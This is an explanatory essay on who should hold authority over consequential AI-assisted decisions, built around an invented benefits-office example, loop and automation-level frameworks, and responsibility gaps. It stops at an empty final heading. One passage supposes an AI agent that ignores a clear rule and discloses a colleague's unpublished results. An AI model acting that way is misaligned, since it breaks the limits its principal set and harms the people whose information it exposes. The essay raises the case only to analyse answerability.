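# Who should decide how powerful AI is used: human authority, operational optimisation and accountability

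## What it means for a person to decide

Organisations now use AI systems to recommend or make decisions about welfare payments, medical treatment, hiring and the use of force. Many of these decisions are consequential, meaning they can seriously affect someone's life, liberty, health, income or rights. Laws, military rules and company policies often require a person to be involved at some point in such decisions. People support this requirement for different reasons, and the differences start to matter once a system performs well.

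One reason to involve a person in a decision is performance. *Human In The Loop*, a reference page from the engineers' professional association IEEE, describes the person as a source of judgment, checking or correction that the system cannot reliably provide. On this view, the person is needed only while the system is unreliable. The wider principle is operational optimisation, which means dividing work between people and machines in whichever way scores best on a measured goal such as speed, cost or error rate. Under this principle, if a hospital found that its doctors made a triage system's results worse, it would remove them from the process.

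The other reason is that some decisions need someone who has the right to make them and can answer for them. Human authority is a person's recognised right to make a decision and the real power to make it differently. Human Rights Watch's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) raises this kind of objection when it argues that weapons which pick and strike targets from sensor readings, without human input, would contravene the rights to life, peaceful assembly, privacy and remedy. A better sensor would not obviously resolve the objection about remedy, since the injured person would still need someone to bring a claim against.

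Campaigners often defend human decision-making on grounds of both performance and responsibility. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early case for banning autonomous weapons, argued that a robot could not tell a frightened civilian from a threatening combatant, and that nobody could satisfactorily be held responsible for a robot's unlawful attack. The first claim is a forecast about performance, so better technology could prove it wrong, but the claim about responsibility could still hold. The two claims therefore need to be assessed separately to judge whether an argument for a human decision-maker will still apply to the next generation of systems.

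### The benefits office

In this invented example, a benefits office pays a monthly income supplement. Each month its software reads every claimant's file and scores how likely it is that the claimant no longer qualifies. If the score is above a set threshold, the software recommends that the office stop the payment. It makes 10,000 such recommendations a month, and a caseworker approves or rejects each one. The company that built the software is the developer, and the office, which uses it on real claimants, is the deployer.

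The office tells the public that a person decides every case. Whether that is true depends on the stage of the decision.

| Stage | What happens in the benefits office | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | The office decides that the system should find people who no longer qualify | Senior managers, within the law on the benefit |
| Setting the threshold | The office fixes the score above which the system recommends a stop | Managers, with advice from the developer |
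| Recommending | The system scores every file and flags 10,000 | The system |
| Authorising | Someone approves or rejects each recommendation | A caseworker |
| Acting | The money stops | The payment software |
| Reviewing | Someone looks at the case again after a complaint | An appeals officer |

The office's statement is true of the authorising stage, because no payment stops until a caseworker approves. It is false of the recommending stage, because no person picked those 10,000 files out of the rest, and no caseworker opens the files that scored below the threshold. The score alone determines the outcome for claimants whose files go unopened. Most of them will be glad of that, but some are receiving money they do not qualify for and may face a demand to repay it a year later. The statement is also false of the acting stage, but this matters little as long as the payment software does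 only what the caseworker approved.

Suppose the office instead let the system stop payments by itself and moved its caseworkers to handling complaints. Nobody would have decided that a particular claimant should lose that month's money. People would still choose the goal, set the threshold and review the cases that claimants brought back, so a spokesperson could say with some truth that people were in charge.

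The same gaps appear with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using software tools. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. It also separates a system's permission to read data from its permissions to draw inferences, use tools and take actions. These are the paper's own working terms, and they fit the benefits office well enough. The system has to read a claimant's records to recommend anything, but that does not mean it should have access to the command that stops the payment.

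### In, on and out of the loop

The most common labels for human involvement describe the point at which a recommendation turns into an action.

- With a human in the loop, the system cannot act on a case until a person approves it. The benefits office works this way.
- With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The office would work this way if payments stopped automatically at the end of the month unless a caseworker stepped in.
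- With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no person is able to approve or stop the individual action.

Human Rights Watch used much the same three categories for weapons in 2012. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, an explainer from the university's AI research institute, uses the term more loosely, for systems in which people give guidance, correct errors or make final decisions. Under that definition, someone who gave the benefits system some guidance last year would count as a human in the loop, and so would the caseworker who can refuse to stop a payment today. A claimant can therefore learn very little from the label alone about who had power over the case.

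The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI list another approach, human-in-command, alongside human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop. The term usually means that people decide how the system works at a high level. In the benefits office, these people would be the managers who choose the goal and the threshold, and they may never see a claimant's file.

The practical difference between having a human in the loop and on the loop is what happens when that person does nothing. Suppose a system recommends stopping certain payments, and half the caseworkers are ill in January. With a human in the loop, the unopened recommendations wait and the payments continue, but with a human on the loop, the payments stop. An office that switches between the two changes the outcome of every file nobody reaches, even if the staff and their screens stay the same.

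The line between on the loop and out of the loop is less firm than the definitions suggest. Human Rights Watch, which opposed fully autonomous weapons, counted a weapon as fully autonomous if the person on the loop supervised it so little that they were effectively out of the loop. Major Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer cited in its report, supported such weapons but agreed that oversight would be ineffective if the operator were a mere rubber stamp. Formally placing a person on the loop therefore does not ensure effective oversight. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence shows it to be wrong, is one way a supervisor can become a rubber stamp.

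*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more exact test, based on the oracle machine from computability theory, the study of what programs can compute. An oracle machine is a program that pauses to send a query to an outside source, then continues with the answer. Here the source is a person. The program T and the person's answers f together compute a function, written T^f, and the test is how far that function depends on f. A query is "real" only if the program can branch at that point and at least two of the branches have different sets of possible outputs. The power to halt the program does not count as a real query.

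Chiodo and colleagues use this to distinguish three arrangements. In trivial monitoring, the program makes no real queries. The person can let it run or halt it, and if it finishes, the result is the same whoever is monitoring it. In an endpoint action, the program makes exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer is the output. In an involved interaction, the program makes several real queries, possibly with no limit fixed in advance, and does more work between them. They give the example of a route planner, where a driver may accept or reject a single route, choose one from a list, or shape the journey from the start, including where and when to travel.

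By this test, a caseworker in the benefits office who can only approve or reject does no more than trivial monitoring, even though she is in the loop by the usual definition. She would perform an endpoint action if she could also reduce the payment, ask for a missing document or give the claimant another month. A form with ten boxes contains no real query if the payment stops whatever she writes in them.

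The test's categories measure how much a person shapes a result, but not how much the result matters to those affected or what happens if that person does nothing. When a caseworker rejects a recommendation and a claimant's payment continues, the rejection counts only as a halt, although for the claimant it is the whole decision. Chiodo and colleagues accept that the power to halt can be a crucial safeguard.

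### Levels of automation

Engineers were dividing work between people and computers long before current AI systems existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how operators and computers share control of underwater vehicles and their sensors and mechanical arms. They introduced a ten-level scale of automation that researchers still cite widely.

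Most people know the scale in the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first, then always informs the person at level 7, informs them on request at level 8, and tells them only what it is set to report at level 9. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person. The benefits office is at level 5, and the version in which payments stop at the end of the month unless a caseworker objects is at level 6.

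The same three researchers also split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different level, which a single number cannot show. The benefits system gathers and analyses information with almost no human help, waits for a person to choose, and then carries out the choice automatically.

Some experimental evidence supports looking at the functions one by one. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports a study in which thirty people ran a simulated control task at various levels of automation, which sometimes failed. Automating the execution of the task helped performance most while everything worked, but it made recovery worse after a failure. Automating the choice between options lowered people's workload and left them more aware of the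 situation, though it improved results only slightly. Performance was significantly worse when person and computer drew up the options together than when either did so alone. A simulator study of thirty people is weak evidence about caseworkers reading files, but the results count against assuming that more human involvement, at whatever point, makes a decision better.

Neither the ten levels nor the four functions cover who chose the goal, who set the threshold or who reviews the outcome. This omission mattered little for an undersea operator, because someone else assigned the task of finding and retrieving an object, and people rarely disputed it. But in a benefits office, a claimant may want to dispute both the goal and the threshold.

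### Authority, control, responsibility and accountability

Authority, control, responsibility and accountability can belong to different people, though people tend to use the words as if they always belonged to the same person. Authority, in the narrow sense, is the recognised right to decide. Control is the power to change what happens. Responsibility can mean that a rule names someone as having made the decision, or that it would be fair to blame them for it. Accountability is a duty to explain a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences.

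Human authority in the full sense requires both the right to decide and the ability to make the decision last. A caseworker lacks it if her contract lets her reject any recommendation but the software puts each rejected case back in the queue every month until somebody approves the recommended stop.

An engineer at the developer may be in the opposite position, with a great deal of control over who might lose a payment but no authority to use it. For example, he might lower the threshold in a routine update and so raise the number of monthly recommendations from 10,000 to 12,000.

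People can be held responsible for automated systems over which they have very little control. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian. According to the account that Chiodo and colleagues draw from the US accident investigation, the car had driven itself for 19 minutes without requiring any action from the employee at the wheel. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but misclassified what it had detected for the next 4.1 seconds. It warned the employee only 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly a human reaction time. The employee bore the criminal and civil liability, and Uber bore none. The employee had been looking down for the last six seconds, allegedly at a phone, and an attentive driver might have braked without a warning, so it would be too strong to say that the employee had no control. But Uber had designed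 a job that consisted of watching a car drive itself.

Accountability can fall on someone who took no part in the individual decision. The director of the benefits office may have to explain to a parliamentary committee why a claimant's benefit was wrongly stopped, and may lose her post over it, without having seen the file. A person can also make a decision without being accountable for it. A caseworker may read each file carefully and have the right and the power to reject any recommendation, but never have to give anyone a reason. If she mistakenly stops a claimant's income, he has nobody to question about it, even though a human made the decision.

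## The case for optimisation and the case for human authority

A benefits office spends time and money having a caseworker check every flagged file, and a supporter of operational optimisation would ask what claimants gain from it. If the software made fewer mistakes without her, her checks could cause more people to wrongly lose their income.

1. Organisations should make consequential decisions well, which means with few errors, little delay and the same treatment for people in the same position.
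2. Statistical rules and AI systems often match or beat experts at such decisions.
3. Human judgment is slow, and it varies from one person to the next.
4. Insisting on a person therefore often brings more errors, longer waits or less equal treatment. Where the decision concerns health or safety, it can cost lives.

### The evidence on rules and experts

Psychologists have argued over the second step since Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* in 1954. Meehl compared two ways of making a prediction from information about a person. An expert can weigh the information informally, perhaps after talking to colleagues, or a fixed formula can combine it. *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reviewed 136 studies covering many kinds of prediction and found that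 the formula was almost always at least as good as the expert.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than human judgement on average. They did substantially better in fewer than half of the studies (33% to 47%, depending on the analysis). Even a modest advantage matters at scale. If the benefits office's caseworkers judged 8,000 of 10,000 files correctly each month, a 10% improvement would mean 800 more correct decisions.

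These studies compare ways of combining information that someone has already collected. That information can include an interviewer's ratings, so a person may still be best at finding out about a claimant's circumstances, even if a formula is better at combining the information.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) gives the example of medical imaging, where current AI systems read scans faster than doctors and sometimes detect diseases such as cancer earlier and more accurately. The research it cites dates from 2019 to 2024, so it is older than today's systems. It also concerns a narrow task, since reading a scan correctly does not determine how to treat the patient.

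The evidence on speed is simpler. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a Nevada plan for an AI tool to draft rulings on disputed unemployment benefits, which aims to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. Someone waiting for rent money would have good reason to want faster rulings, but the five-minute figure is a target and does not show that the rulings would be right.

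Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, uses sentencing in US federal courts as an example of the problem of consistency. Judges once had to follow sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a very simple algorithm. From 2005 the Supreme Court gave them more freedom to depart from the guidelines. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies also found wider racial disparities. Huq accepts that a disparity does not prove a sentence wrong, but similar offenders have reason to object if their sentences depend on which judge they get.

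He also describes how, in 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning system for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from the community, the city went back to human decisions, which had a far lower success rate.

Whether machines are also fairer is harder to say. Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's claim that automation protects minorities because it limits the discretion of officials who may be unconsciously biased. Danaher does not endorse the claim, because designers can build their own biases into a program, but he thinks careful designers may be able to reduce these biases.

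Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that flaws in human judgment do not show that machines would judge better. They say that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which the usual comparison between humans and machines overlooks. If they are right, the first step of the case for optimisation is incomplete, because a good decision depends on more than accuracy, speed and equal treatment.

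### What a person might notice

Many governments favour a human decision-maker in principle. *The right to human decision* (2026) lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed a right to one. Huq looked for a general justification for such a right and did not find one. He points out that people design every system and choose its training data, so any system would satisfy a right to some human involvement. To be meaningful, the right has to require a person's judgment after the system has classified a particular individual.

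A useful test of each argument for that person is whether it would still hold if the machine were always more accurate than anyone who could replace it.

The most intuitive argument for human authority is that a person can notice something the system missed. Huq takes an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, from Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when someone took the trouble to look into it.

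Huq doubts that a right to human review would help overall. He imagines an Elizabeth Taylor who appeals even though the system correctly turned her down. The reviewer hears from both women and cannot easily tell who is honest. Wealth and education may also be better predictors of who appeals than the strength of the case. If the reviewer wrongly reverses the decision, Elizabeth receives housing assistance that is then unavailable to someone who qualifies.

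He adds that the law often sets in advance which facts count. If a benefit depends only on income, an unusual life story cannot change the decision. And if the data regularly omit something relevant, correcting the system helps more people than correcting one file. This is a strong argument for repairing systems, but a weaker one for leaving Taylor without housing until the repair is finished. An office with enough staff could repair the system and help Taylor in the meantime.

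People can also be wrong about what matters. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Simpson describes a 2016 match at the board game Go between DeepMind's AlphaGo program and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In the second game, AlphaGo made a move that shocked the expert commentators. The program estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Later commentary credited the move with winning the game, but a reviewer who rejected every recommendation that looked wrong would have rejected it. Simpson asks whether a military commander should trust similarly strange advice over her own judgment.

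However, many consequential decisions lack the undisputed measure of success that Go has. Suppose the benefits system can tell perfectly whether a claimant missed a reporting deadline. Somebody must still decide whether a mother should be excused for missing it because her child was in hospital before the system's answer to that question can be accurate or inaccurate. If the machine is always more accurate, a person's ability to notice missing facts no longer matters, but someone still has to judge how much weight the facts should carry.

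Huq accepts part of this. He would not use machines where no measurement tracks the quality being judged, as when an employer has no good measure of job performance, or where the decision involves a moral judgment. Yet he counts predictions for bail and sentencing among the suitable uses. Assessing how dangerous an offender is may be a matter of prediction, but sentencing also involves deciding how severely to punish him, which is partly a moral question. Huq also says, correctly, that nobody has a right to mercy, because mercy is discretionary. But people can receive mercy only if an official has the discretion to grant it.

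### Reasons and a hearing

People who lose an income or a home can reasonably ask for an explanation and a chance to reply, and they may want both even if the result would stay the same. Research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler links being heard by an official with greater respect for the law afterwards, though other researchers have recently challenged that evidence.

Huq replies that states often act without giving reasons. Police stop people in the street, and the US Supreme Court declines to hear cases, usually with no explanation. He also argues that machine decisions have reasons behind them, because designers chose the system's goal, data and features. Human minds are also hard to inspect, and a judge may not know exactly why she found a witness convincing.

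The designers' reasons explain the rule, but a claimant needs to know how the office applied it to him. Even if the office has good grounds for treating a second bank account as a warning sign, he can't correct its mistake unless he knows that it took his brother's account for his own. The Supreme Court's practice of declining cases without giving reasons does not show that a benefits office may stop someone's income without giving any.

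Under the Nevada plan, the tool would read hearing transcripts and documents, recommend a ruling and supply its own analysis. At least one human referee would review the draft. If she agreed, she would sign it and issue the decision. If she disagreed, she would revise it, and the state agency would investigate the discrepancy. The claimant would receive written reasons signed by a referee, but he could not tell whether she had reached the conclusion for those reasons or had only found nothing obviously wrong with them.

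Even if a machine were always more accurate than a person, claimants would still have grounds to demand reasons, because knowing that a system is reliable on average does not let them check an unexplained decision. This does not mean that the reasons must come from a person. A system that disclosed the facts it relied on, and rescored the file when a claimant corrected one, might serve the claimant better than a referee's signature.

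A hearing is harder to replace if its value lies in another person listening. Huq suspects that wanting a human listener may be little more than an aesthetic preference, which later generations may not share. He could be right about a parking fine, but a guess about what later generations will want is a poor reason to refuse a hearing to someone about to lose their home.

### Public power and the people who hold it

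Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit what people can do. His argument adapts one by the philosopher David Estlund about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If good results alone made power legitimate, people who know more would have a claim to rule everyone else. Estlund objects that a government must also be able to justify its procedures in terms that the people subject to them can understand.

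Danaher argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by limiting both. He illustrates the loss of understanding with Amazon warehouses in which software assigns each item to wherever there is shelf space. The workers know the purpose of the arrangement, but they cannot find anything without the software. When the state uses coercion, he says, such a general understanding is not enough, and citizens must be able to examine the factors that produce a decision.

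He sees three obstacles to systems that would allow this. Companies and governments keep their programs secret, machine-learning systems produce rules that their programmers cannot always explain, and each new program is usually built on top of many others.

This argument holds even if the machine is always more accurate. A good record makes the problem more likely, because it encourages governments to depend on systems that nobody understands. But Danaher judges legitimacy by results as well as procedure, and he cites detecting tax evasion as a case where algorithms could do a lot of good. He therefore does not recommend simply blocking them.

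Danaher's argument also gives little support to having a caseworker approve each file. She cannot properly review a system she cannot interpret, and even if the system is interpretable, she will probably need experts to explain it, which shifts power to them. People already rely on experts in this way, but Danaher sees this as a compromise to overcome if possible. Huq doubts the underlying requirement that a state must involve each person in its decisions to be legitimate.

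A separate democratic argument is that public power must be held by people whom others can remove. Voters can remove a government, and a government can dismiss an official. This argument also holds, because a ruler whom nobody could remove would be undemocratic even if he always decided well. But it requires a removable person in charge of the system, not necessarily one deciding every case, and caseworkers rarely face elections anyway. If a minister can withdraw the software and voters can remove the minister, that requirement may be met even when payments stop automatically. It is not met if the office has dismissed its trained staff and can no longer pay anyone without the software.

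### Dignity and being judged as an individual

Another objection is that handing a grave decision to a machine treats the person it affects as an object. Its best-known philosophical source is Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. Germany's Constitutional Court relied on human dignity in 2006 when it struck down a law that would have let the state shoot down a hijacked plane in some circumstances. But people would have given that order, and the ruling concerned what the state may do to passengers, so it does not show that having a human decide is enough to respect dignity.

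Huq thinks a human decision can be more degrading than an automated one. An official in a crowded benefits or court system may rank someone in a few minutes, discuss their failings in public and dislike them for bad reasons. Some claimants might well prefer an impersonal score to explaining their debts to a stranger.

A narrower version of the objection is that the state should judge people on their own conduct, not on what similar people have done. Huq adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. The laptop's owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. If the screen had been another colour, the friend would have noticed, but the owner would still have believed it was blue.

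Evidence like the owner's can support a forecast, but it is a poor basis for blame. Suppose the benefits office accuses a claimant of hiding income because 95% of people with similar files did so. He could have reported all his income and still faced the accusation. Huq grants that punishing people on such evidence would not deter them, but he treats deterrence as the state's concern, not the individual's. But the claimant has his own complaint, because he could have done nothing to avoid the accusation.

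That complaint still applies to the machine that is always more accurate if its accuracy comes only from group statistics. The remedy is to use evidence about this claimant, such as his bank records. Huq notes that a machine can use individual evidence, and that a person can also rely on statistics.

Some people believe on principle that humans should make certain decisions, and campaigners argue this most strongly against weapons that choose their own targets. Accuracy figures cannot refute this belief, but those who hold it still need to say how many additional wrongful outcomes they would accept to keep those decisions in human hands. They also need a person who really considers each case, because signing off after five seconds would do little to protect anyone's dignity.

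### When following the machine is rational

A caseworker who has the authority to decide can still be wise to follow the software. Lange asks when this is so, and suggests that an AI system may count as an artificial epistemic authority, a source demonstrably better placed than its user to know the truth in some field.

The simplest policy would be to follow the system's judgment instead of one's own. Suppose the software is right about 95 files in 100 and the caseworker about 85. If she overrules it every time they disagree, the final decisions will be right in only about 85. If each file has only two possible answers, she improves on the software only if she is right more than half the times she overrules it.

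Lange nevertheless rejects complete replacement. AI systems do not show the hesitation or reasoning that might warn a user of a mistake. A doctor who adopts an AI's diagnosis without understanding it gives up her own grounds for belief without gaining new ones, and over time she may lose the skill to check. Lange argues that users should treat the output as one weighty reason among others and follow it by default, but withhold or reconsider their trust in four situations, which the benefits office can illustrate.

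- The question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable. The office might have tested the software on employees and then used it on the self-employed.
- The system shows systematic bias or makes recurring errors, for example by repeatedly counting a one-off payment as a monthly wage.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider, such as a letter that the claimant has just handed over.

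The last condition is hard to apply when nobody can tell the caseworker what the system considered. People may also see exceptions too often. Huq cites studies in which probation officers made a risk tool less accurate by overriding it. Experiments on people working with AI test this tendency more directly.

These conditions concern what a person should believe, and a source's reliability is a reason to believe it but does not give it the right to decide. A caseworker may reasonably accept the software's finding that a claimant's income is over the limit, while her office leaves her to decide whether to stop his payment. Lange presents his account as an argument for human oversight that does not depend on moral values. That argument weakens as systems improve, because an overseer who was there only to catch errors would have little to do if the four situations almost never arose. In 2025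 he thought few AI systems would easily meet his standard, though some narrow medical-imaging systems came close after rigorous clinical testing.

### What each side needs to show

Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning one from a system that meets standards of due process, privacy and equality. Courts and regulators would enforce this right, mainly by examining whole systems. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* reads him as calling for better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. Huq's proposal is most attractive where everyone can recognise a better decision.

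Optimisation should prevail only if people agree on the outcome they want and someone can check whether the system achieved it. The system must also outperform the staff who would otherwise do the work, on the people it will affect, and an average from 136 older studies is not enough to show this. Those people must be able to see and correct the facts about them, and an official who can be removed from office must be able to withdraw the system. Finding defective pipes comes close to meeting these conditions. Digging up a pipe shows whether the prediction was right, and predicting a defect does not involve blaming anyone, although residents may still want an official to answer for which streets come first.

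The case for human authority is stronger than the case for optimisation only when the decision involves something that greater accuracy would not supply, such as a moral question that nobody has settled in advance or a hearing that matters because another person is listening. The person deciding also needs enough time, information and power to reach a different result from the machine's. If the machine predicts the relevant facts better than that person does, defenders of human authority must either let the person rely on it for those facts or accept more errors.

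Many decisions involve both kinds of question. Whether a claimant earned more than the limit in March is a question of fact, and software may answer it better than a caseworker. Whether to demand the money back from someone who misread a confusing form is a question of fairness. The office could give the first question to the software and the second to a person, provided the software's answer does not automatically trigger a demand for repayment.

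## Procedural and moral responsibility

Suppose the benefits office gives the question of fairness to a caseworker, who decides whether a payment should stop and whose name goes on the letter to the claimant. She has procedural responsibility because the office's process names her as the person who approved the decision. Whether she is also morally responsible depends on whether it would be fair to blame her if the decision turned out to be wrong.

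The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of "responsible" in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), and all of them can apply to the caseworker.

- Role responsibility covers the duties that come with a position. She has a duty to check the files that the software flags.
- Causal responsibility means having brought something about. Her approval helped to cause the payment to stop, and so did the software's recommendation.
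- Liability responsibility means being open to punishment, a claim for compensation or blame. Hart separated legal from moral liability, since a court can order people to pay for harm even when they did nothing blameworthy.
- Capacity responsibility is the ability to understand what one is doing, reason about it and control one's own behaviour. Most adults have it and small children do not.

Procedural responsibility is a kind of role responsibility, and an organisation can create it by writing someone's job title into a procedure. Moral responsibility, as this report uses the term, is closest to Hart's moral liability. It depends on what the person knew and could do at the time, so no procedure can create it.

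Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. The person must have had enough control over what happened and must have known enough about it. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, calls these the control condition and the epistemic condition. A caseworker who could not have rejected a recommendation fails the control condition. If she could have rejected it but had no way of knowing it was wrong, she fails the epistemic condition.

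Someone who follows a software recommendation may not fully know what they are doing. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) imagines a human resources executive, Herbert, who has the final say over hiring. Herbert rejects an applicant, April, because his company's software recommends it. The software is biased against Black women, but it is officially accredited, so Herbert has good reason to trust it, and he cannot see how it reached its recommendation. He knows that he is rejecting April, but not that he is discriminating against her. Kozlovski concludes that Herbert is not directly to blame for the discrimination. Herbert also cannot justify the discrimination, and it does not reflect his values.

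The two kinds of responsibility can therefore come apart in either direction, as these cases from the benefits office show.

| | Morally responsible | Not morally responsible |
|---|---|---|
| **Procedurally responsible** | A caseworker reads proof that a claimant still qualifies, but approves the stop because he was rude to her on the phone. | A caseworker approves a stop because her screen shows a salary. It belongs to the claimant's brother, and she has no way of finding that out. |
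| **Not procedurally responsible** | An engineer at the developer lowers the threshold, knowing that the software will flag many people who qualify, and hides the change. | A clerk in the post room sends out the letter that ends the payment. He does not know what it says and could not change it. |

Blame comes in degrees, so real cases fit these categories less neatly. The caseworker who saw the wrong salary would be partly to blame if she had noticed the same kind of mix-up several times that month and told nobody. People can also be to blame for causing their own lack of knowledge or control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the standard example of a drunk driver. She may be incapable of driving safely by the time she crashes, but she chose to drink when she knew she would be driving.

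### The responsibility gap

In the table, someone is to blame for the engineer's secret change even though his name isn't in any file. The case is harder when nobody, named or unnamed, seems to meet the conditions for blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias raised the problem in 2004 for machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow applied it to autonomous weapons in 2007. The argument runs roughly as follows.

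1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they had enough knowledge of what was happening and enough control over it.
2. Some systems learn from data or experience, so the people who build and use them cannot fully predict or control what they will do in a particular case.
3. When such a system causes harm, its developers and users may therefore fail the conditions for blame.
4. Blaming or punishing the system itself would make no sense.
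5. Some of these harms will therefore have nobody whom it is fair to blame.

Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires someone who can justly bear responsibility for the deaths. The argument is also a problem for operational optimisation. Kiener observes that the best-performing AI systems tend to be the hardest to understand and control, so an organisation that chooses purely on performance may choose the system whose actions are hardest to hold anyone responsible for.

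The third step is the weakest, because people who cannot predict what a system will do in one case may still know how often it goes wrong. Suppose tests show that 5 in 100 of the benefits software's recommendations are mistaken. The managers do not know which claimants will suffer, but they know that 10,000 recommendations a month will include about 500 mistakes. If they use the software and check nothing, they have chosen to take that risk with claimants' income. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar point about someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person cannot predict the result, but cannot blame the coin for it, because they chose to rely on chance.

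This reply works best when the managers chose badly. Suppose instead that caseworkers doing the same job would have made 1,500 mistakes, and that the managers tested the software properly and set up a good appeals process. The managers may then have done nothing blameworthy, although 500 people still receive wrong recommendations. The same is true of many ordinary risks. A health service that offers a vaccine knows that a few patients will react badly, and people do not usually blame someone for each reaction. But a claimant who loses his rent money will still want somebody to explain what happened.

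Kiener thinks that people owe such explanations even when they are not at fault. He understands responsibility as answerability, meaning that others can properly ask a person to justify what they did. In his view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. He illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver has done nothing wrong, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the death has nothing to do with him. The driver owes it to the parents to explain what happened, assure them that he took care, and acknowledge his part in it.

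Kiener then replaces the lorry with an AI-operated one. Engineers wrote the software, testers simulated unusual situations, compliance officers checked it against safety standards, designers decided which alerts the user would see, and the user relied on it. He argues that many people are answerable for the harm, so the difficulty is dealing with an abundance of responsibility.

Kiener addresses a different question from Matthias and Sparrow, who asked whether anyone can fairly be blamed. The lorry driver cannot, so someone could accept Kiener's account of answerability and still believe in a gap in blame. Other philosophers reject that account. David Shoemaker, whom Kiener discusses, denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident does not reflect any judgment that the driver made. Even so, Kiener's view is useful to the claimant, who would not have to prove that the managers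 were negligent before asking them why they trusted the software.

People might also accept responsibility voluntarily. *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* (2022) discusses a proposal that military commanders must agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for any harm their autonomous weapons cause. The article defends a milder alternative, in which people can make themselves answerable for such harm before or after it happens. The milder version is easier to defend because agreeing to take blame does not make a person deserve it. For example, a director can sincerely promise to answer claimants' questions about a system even if she cannot fully predict what it will do.

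*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to AI agents. Its example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a research leader. Approving each message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, so she sets its rules beforehand, including when it must consult her, and revises them after inspecting what it did. If the agent discloses a colleague's unpublished results, she is answerable even if she was not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions.

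Baum and colleagues also distinguish four ways the arrangement can fail. The rules may be badly specified, something may go wrong in translating them for the agent, the agent may not comply, or the later inspection may miss the problem. Different people may be responsible for different failures. A badly written rule suggests that the research leader is at fault, but if the agent ignores a clear rule, she has reason to question its developer.

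### An older problem of many hands

Responsibility could be hard to trace in large organisations long before they used AI. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is difficult to say who is responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum made a similar argument about computer systems in 1996. *Moral Responsibility, AI, and Complex Collectives* (Kiener, 2023) applies the problem to AI, whose development and use involve users, computer scientists, engineers and regulators.

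Several people could easily contribute to wrongly stopping someone's payments at the benefits office. The office gives the developer old records to train the software on, without mentioning that they leave out self-employed people. A manager sets the threshold using the developer's test results. A caseworker then approves the stop because the score is high. Each of them makes a small mistake or none, and each could reasonably expect someone else to catch the problem.

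Some philosophers think the supposedly new gap is really this old problem. *Uncovering the gap* argues that it reduces to a familiar question, either of many hands or of whether a group can itself be responsible, depending on how one understands the agency of AI systems. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, likewise locate the problem in how people think about responsibility rather than in advanced technology.

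Responsibility gaps are an old problem, but AI may make them worse. Baum and colleagues point out that a manager who delegates work to a person can ask whether he understands why it matters, and correct him if he does not. A similar conversation with an AI agent may not change how it behaves. Still, the comparison with older organisations weakens the case that these gaps are inevitable. If the benefits office had recorded who was supposed to check the training data, it would have been much easier to say who failed to do so. People can also blame the office as a whole for having no such check, even if no single employee deserves much blame.

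### The moral crumple zone

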